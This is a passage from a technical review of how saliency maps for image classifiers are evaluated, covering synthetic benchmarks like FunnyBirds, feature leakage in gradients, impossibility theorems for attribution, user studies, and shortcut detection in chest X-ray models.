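The tests so far check where a map falls, but not whether it gives the right weight to each piece of evidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, to test this. Every bird has a beak (4 versions), wings (6), feet (4), eyes (3) and a tail (9). They chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as classes and generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

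Because a program draws the birds, it can leave out the beak and draw whatever would be behind it. The researchers also removed random parts from half of the training images. If the remaining parts fitted several classes, the training treated all of those as equally correct. Training on incomplete birds avoids the main objection to the deletion test, which is that it gives the network images unlike those it was trained on.

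For one of their scores, Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn and record how far the class score falls. They add up the saliency on each part and calculate the rank correlation $\rho_n$ between the two lists for every image $n$:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

A perfect order scores 1 and an unrelated order scores about 0.5. Another score tests whether the map follows the class. The tester picks two wrong classes that each share two parts with the bird, makes a map for each, and checks whether each map gives more weight to its own class's parts. Guessing would score 0.5 here too. This test uses only images where removing the parts affects the network's scores as expected, so the network shouldn't be the cause of a failure.

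In the table, the first number in each cell is for the order of the parts and the second for following the class.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.67 |

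On ResNet-50, a score of 0.55 means an average rank correlation of 0.1, so the Grad-CAM maps gave almost no information about which part mattered most. They were much better at identifying the set of important parts. When the researchers kept only the parts that Grad-CAM marked as important, ResNet-50 made the same prediction for 74% of the birds. When they used integrated gradients to choose the parts, it did so for 94%.

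The low scores for order may not be entirely due to errors in the maps. Removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a real network needn't work that way. If the tail and the wings are each enough to identify the bird, removing either one may hardly change the network's score, although removing both would. When removing different parts lowers the score by nearly equal amounts, their exact order also means little.

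BagNet, a network that classifies patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the results, had the highest overall score. Its map comes directly from that sum, so it leaves out less of the network's computation. The ranking of the other methods varied by network. Grad-CAM's overall score was slightly higher than that of integrated gradients on VGG-16 and clearly lower on the other two networks.

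The cartoon setting limits what these scores show about photographs. The removable parts are distinct objects with clear outlines, and the background contains no information about the class. The researchers tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results barely changed. A classifier of real birds might use background objects such as a branch or a feeder.

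### Gradients on a block without information

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the gradient itself with a simpler design. Each image had two small blocks, stacked in either order. One block showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other showed a square pattern that was the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the whole pattern block changed almost none of their predictions.

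The gradient maps nevertheless marked both blocks, for an 18-layer ResNet and for a simpler fully connected network. To find out why, the researchers trained new networks on images where the digit was always on top. Their gradient maps marked only the digit. The researchers concluded that the map for one image also marks the places where the digit appears in other images, and called this feature leakage.

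An example with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the signal, 1 or −1, appears in one of two positions, the other position holds 0, and the network computes $S = x_1 + x_2$. For the input $(1, 0)$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so it marks the empty position as strongly as the one with the signal. The gradient is correct, because a signal placed in the empty position would change the score, but it doesn't show which position supplied the evidence for this input. Gradient times input gives $(1, 0)$, which marks only the signal, but only because the empty position is exactly zero. The square pattern in the experiment was not zero.

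Shah and colleagues prove that training needn't give a network a steeper slope at the position that holds the signal, even though a hidden layer could in principle allow this. In their simplified data, an image has $d$ blocks and the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they show that some classifier with the largest possible margin (the distance by which it gets even its hardest cases right) has a gradient that is equally large on all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the rest. The theorem doesn't show that training always finds this classifier, but a network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

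Adversarial training removed most of the leakage. It trains the network on images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes, so the network learns not to react to small changes. The gradients of these networks marked the digit and left out the pattern. However, adversarial training produces a different classifier, so the cleaner map doesn't explain the original classifier.

The researchers also looked for the problem in ordinary pictures. They retrained the network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and again on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the network learned better from the pixels with the smallest gradients when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. Leakage is one possible reason, but the objections to retraining tests apply here too, since the shape of the remaining regions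 can also affect accuracy.

### A question that some maps cannot answer

A planted cue tests a method on particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that holds for every method with two properties. One is completeness, which they write for a general baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[f(X)\big]$$

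Here $\phi_j$ is the value the method gives to feature $j$ of the input $x$, and the baseline can be a single image or a collection of images. The other property is linearity. If the network's output is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature must get the same value as it would if its own function were the whole network. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that adds features in different orders and averages their effects.

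The theorem concerns questions about changing one feature within a certain distance of its present value, such as whether increasing it would raise the score, or whether the score would change at all. The second question applies to a suspected cue, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues show that someone who sees only the values from a complete and linear method can't, in general, answer such questions better than by guessing.

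The core of the argument needs only one input. Let its value be 2 and the baseline 0, and consider three functions that a small ReLU network can compute:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Near 2, the output is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | rising |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | flat |
| $\min(2x,\ 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | falling |

Completeness requires the method to give the input a value of $1 - 0 = 1$ in all three cases. Suppose a user who sees this value answers "falling" with probability $h$ and "rising" otherwise. The user is right about the falling function with probability $h$ and about the rising one with probability $1 - h$. These probabilities add up to 1 for any $h$, so on average across the two functions the user does no better than by tossing a coin. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when a network sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's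 value depends only on its own function.

The value can also change when the function near the input stays the same. If a function still equals 1 and is rising at $x = 2$, but equals 5 at the baseline, the input's value becomes −4. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would lower the score, and a value of zero doesn't mean that the network ignores the feature.

The plain gradient gives the right answers here: ½, 0 and −1. The earlier argument for integrated gradients, in which Sundararajan and colleagues used the middle function to show that the gradient fails, was about a different question. For that function, integrated gradients correctly shows that the input raised the output from 0 to 1, while the gradient correctly shows that a slight change now would have no effect. Which map to use depends on which of these the user wants to know.

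The theorem is about what users can't learn from a method that satisfies both its conditions, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey therefore aren't quite right to summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that claim, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are.

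The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers the worst case. It requires a class of networks flexible enough to include functions like the three above, and a baseline outside the range of changes in question. Trained networks might rarely behave like those functions, although the researchers also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where a complete and linear method usually identifies the model correctly. It also doesn't cover methods without completeness, such as Grad-CAM and RISE, but that isn't evidence that they do better.

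The researchers recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then running the network many times to answer it. For the watermark, one would add it to some images, remove it from others and record the scores, much as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm that their networks relied on a planted cue. This test is more direct than any saliency map, but someone has to suspect the watermark first. A map can draw attention to the watermark if the inspected images contain it, and adding or removing it can then rule out a false alarm.

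## Giving maps to people: crowd workers and radiologists

A map that marks a watermark is useful only if the viewer notices the watermark and draws the right conclusion. Researchers can test this by giving people a task with a right answer and measuring whether a map helps. Zunino and colleagues used a less strict test in their study of guided training, asking people which of two maps they preferred.

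### Naming the class and choosing the network

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two crowd studies of this kind. For the first, they chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 with exactly two annotated classes and made a map for each class. They asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two classes a map showed, and collected nine answers for each of 90 pairs of image and class.

Workers named the right class for 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps and 53.33% of the DeconvNet maps. Multiplying either kind of map by Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61.23%. Guessing would give about 50%, so guided backpropagation didn't help, as expected, since it produces nearly the same map for every class. But 61.23% is still low for maps meant to show only one of the two objects. Either the maps often covered both objects or the workers found them hard to read.

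The second study compared AlexNet and VGG-16. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09% against 69.20%. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so nobody could tell from the predictions which was better. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

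Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps can help people place their trust in the more accurate network. However, workers already showed most of this preference with guided backpropagation maps, which show little about the evidence for a class. They may simply have preferred the cleaner picture. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and VGG-16's are 3, so VGG-16's maps can show finer detail. With only one pair of networks, the study can't separate this explanation from the researchers' own. A better test would use a pair in which the less accurate network has the sharper maps.

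### Judging whether a prediction is right

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people catch a classifier's mistakes, in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. Some studies used Grad-CAM, and others used networks designed to be easier to interpret, such as BagNet.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw maps for four possible classes of the same image and chose the correct class. A further question asked which of the four the network had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't answer by recognising the object. These are the results for Grad-CAM, in per cent:

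| | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Chose the correct class | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Chose the network's answer | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions, and on the bird photographs they believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. When the network was wrong about a bird, participants identified the class it had predicted about half the time, but they chose the correct class only about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The maps therefore helped them somewhat to identify the network's prediction but hardly helped them judge whether it was right.

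That may not be a fault in the maps. A network can rely on a bird's head and still get the species wrong, and a faithful map would then mark the head, much as it would for a correct answer. People can use a map to catch an error only if the error shows in which parts of the image the network relied on.

Participants valued the explanations even though they got limited help from them. Averaged over all the studies, they would choose a classifier without explanations only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one, such as driving.

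*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for having people rate vague concepts on a fine scale, because such ratings differ greatly from person to person. It also criticizes the way *HIVE* presents prototype-based networks, which compare parts of an image with examples from training. These objections matter less for the Grad-CAM results in the distinction task, where each answer was either right or wrong.

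Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people more of the information they would have in practice. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the network's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw one kind of visual aid, such as a heatmap from a program that finds the main object in a picture without access to the classifier, or the three training images of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph.

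Each participant judged 30 photographs, some correctly classified, some misclassified, and some altered to fool the network. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Visual aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Main object, without the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

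On ImageNet, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another, and people did significantly better with the training images than with Grad-CAM. On the dogs, people were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or the training images than with no aid. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a heatmap often covers a large part of the dog without showing which feature matters, and that a training image may show a breed that a lay person can't distinguish from the right one.

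The heatmaps look more useful on unaltered ImageNet photographs, when results are weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur. A rule that accepts the network's answer when its confidence is high enough was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap were right about 87% to 89% of the time. But that range includes people who saw the heatmap made without the classifier, so pointing out the main object may have been enough to help, whether or not the network had used it.

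Both studies also compared people's answers with results from the pointing game. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between a map's localisation scores and participants' confidence in the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between a pointing-game hit and people's accuracy for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and negligible correlations for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both collections. They calculated these correlations only for photographs that the network had classified correctly, so the figures don't show whether a miss could help someone notice an error.

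### Predicting the network's answer

People may learn how a classifier works without being able to tell whether its answer is right. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 1,150 participants to predict the network's answer, correct or not. Participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times, with new images each time. Hiding the maps during the test kept them from giving the answers away.

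The researchers measured usefulness as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{\Pr\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{\Pr\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}$ is the prediction of people who studied $K$ images with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is the prediction of people who studied the same images without maps. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

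In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape, and the third used two species of fox that an ImageNet classifier often confused. A control group saw the older kind of saliency map, which marks eye-catching parts of a picture without using the classifier.

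| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most when the network's answer depended on the background. After the second session, people who had seen its maps predicted 85.7% of the network's answers, compared with 66.2% for people who had seen none. This is good evidence that people can learn something true about a classifier from a map, even though a map that always marked the dog would have misled them here.

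On the leaves, only the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no maps. Their finer detail may have helped people notice veins and leaf edges. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map marks the ears of both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This correlation rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, but the explanation is plausible. It would also explain why people couldn't have recognised the blurred backgrounds as a cue from a map.

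The researchers also compared usefulness with the deletion score and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. They warn that making maps more faithful may not make them more useful. The deletion score depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels, so it is safer to conclude only that a better deletion score may not make a map more useful.

### Understanding, satisfaction and trust

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, April 2025) compared people's opinions of maps with their performance and with mathematical scores. The researchers analysed the answers of 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. LIME hides parts of an image and uses the changes in the output to estimate how much each part matters.

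For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They estimated how accurate the classifier was on that class and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly. Afterwards, they rated their satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
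| Wrong predictions about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of saliency inside the box | 39% | 44% | 41% |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, but they were no more satisfied or trusting. The differences in performance were small, and the study had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether any of the maps helped. The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM, because its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the LIME maps had only a faint photograph behind them and the guided backpropagation maps had none.

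Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores, and Kares and colleagues tentatively suggest it for audits where faithfulness matters most. This advice is hard to accept, because none of the seven scores tests whether a map changes with the class or with the network's weights, and guided backpropagation's maps change little with either.

The researchers then examined whether people did better on classes whose maps had better scores. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, having more of the saliency inside the annotated box was associated with more accurate estimates. Better deletion scores were also associated with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. But better insertion scores for LIME were associated with less accurate estimates. With Grad-CAM and LIME, estimates were more accurate for classes whose maps changed more when the image changed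 slightly, although researchers usually consider such instability a defect.

These relations rest on only 12 classes. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes, so the results may look more certain than they are. For example, large objects tend to raise the share of saliency inside the box and may also make it easier to guess how well the classifier does. The unexpected results could have similar causes, but they are still a good reason not to substitute any of these scores for a user study.

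### Radiologists as a benchmark

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) instead asked radiologists to mark the evidence themselves and compared their marks with saliency maps. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from the CheXpert collection, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or a support device like a pacemaker. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The second group's agreement with the first served as the human benchmark.

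The researchers tested seven saliency methods. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 classifier generally did best, so they compared it with the radiologists. They measured the intersection over union between the outlines and the map's brightest region. They also measured a hit rate, which is how often the map's peak or the radiologist's point falls inside the first group's outline. They used only images in which the classifier had correctly detected the finding, to avoid penalising a map for a wrong prediction.

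Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower and the hit rate 65.9% lower. It was generally largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. We would expect some of this because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse.

The maps' overlap was significantly higher than the radiologists', however, for collapsed lung tissue and for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces. For consolidation it was 56.1% higher. These regions can have vague borders, so the two groups of radiologists may have drawn different outlines, which would lower the human benchmark.

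The hit rate is the pointing game with radiologists' outlines, and it has the same weakness. For example, the classifier detected support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's peak fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The map may have been wrong, or the classifier may have relied on something that often accompanies a device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a poor result comes from the classifier or the saliency method.

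The human benchmark improves on the ordinary pointing game by showing how well a second expert does at the same task, so a reader can see how much of a method's shortfall might come from disagreement over the outlines. But it doesn't measure how well a perfectly faithful map would do.

### Can a map warn of an error at a new hospital?

A hospital could use saliency maps to warn that a particular prediction may be wrong, without comparing the maps with outlines. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this idea in November 2026 in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

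They first repeated the pointing test on 520 of the Stanford findings. The Grad-CAM peak was inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

The main test measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest, using the same calculation as lift. If a low value means the network relied on something outside the chest, such values should help identify false alarms, which made up 47% to 66% of the networks' positive findings.

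The saliency measure rarely helped to tell correct positive findings from false ones. For the DenseNet, the probability that a correct positive finding scored higher on it than a false one was 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. A probability of 0.5 is chance. The network's confidence did better at all three sites, at 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the saliency measure to a detector based on confidence never improved this probability by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse. The detector had learned to count a map concentrated on the chest as a sign of error, because such maps went with slightly more errors at the NIH, but in Hanoi they went with fewer.

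Nobody looked at the maps in this study, and a radiologist might notice more than a single number captures. The measure would miss a map that stays inside the chest but marks the wrong part of a lung. However, Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

The way class activation maps are computed is another reason not to treat a map as a second opinion. In a network that ends in global average pooling, the map only rearranges the calculation of the class score, so it can't provide independent evidence that the decision is right.

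### Finding a hospital's markings

Saliency maps have been more useful for finding a fault that affects many predictions. The strongest practical evidence comes from chest X-ray classifiers that relied on signs of where an image came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

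The researchers suspected that the network had partly learned to recognise the hospital. They trained a second network to do only that, and it correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its class activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. The token differed between hospitals, so it could serve as a clue to how common pneumonia was at each one.

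These maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token. The token also wasn't the only clue to the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells in the map's 7 by 7 grid were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering up the token would have left most of the clues in the image.

Zech and colleagues needed other checks to link the pneumonia predictions to the hospital. They first ranked patients by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, ignoring the X-rays, and got an AUC of 0.861. They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each system. With equal rates of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai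 and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

The Indiana figures are uncertain because the collection had only 39 pneumonia cases. But the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue, and this evidence doesn't depend on a saliency map. The map showed one visible form that the clue could take.

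In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to examine recent COVID-19 detectors. They found that the detectors relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease, and failed when tested in new hospitals. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these features included left and right markers, text annotations and image borders. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* notes that DeGrave and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, which can produce synthetic images, as well as saliency maps.

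DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a detector at another hospital isn't enough to rule out a shortcut. If both hospitals tend to use the same marker for their sicker patients, a detector that relies on the marker will do well at both. A saliency map can then provide a clue to the shortcut that the accuracy figures don't.

Later maps of COVID-19 detectors show why such a clue needs checking. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer gradient maps also marked wires, tubes and annotations, which the researchers say "possibly" shows reliance on shortcuts. They are right to be cautious, because gradient maps in the experiments with planted tags also marked tags that the network ignored. Editing the wires and annotations out of the X-rays and rerunning the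 detector would show whether its predictions depend on them.
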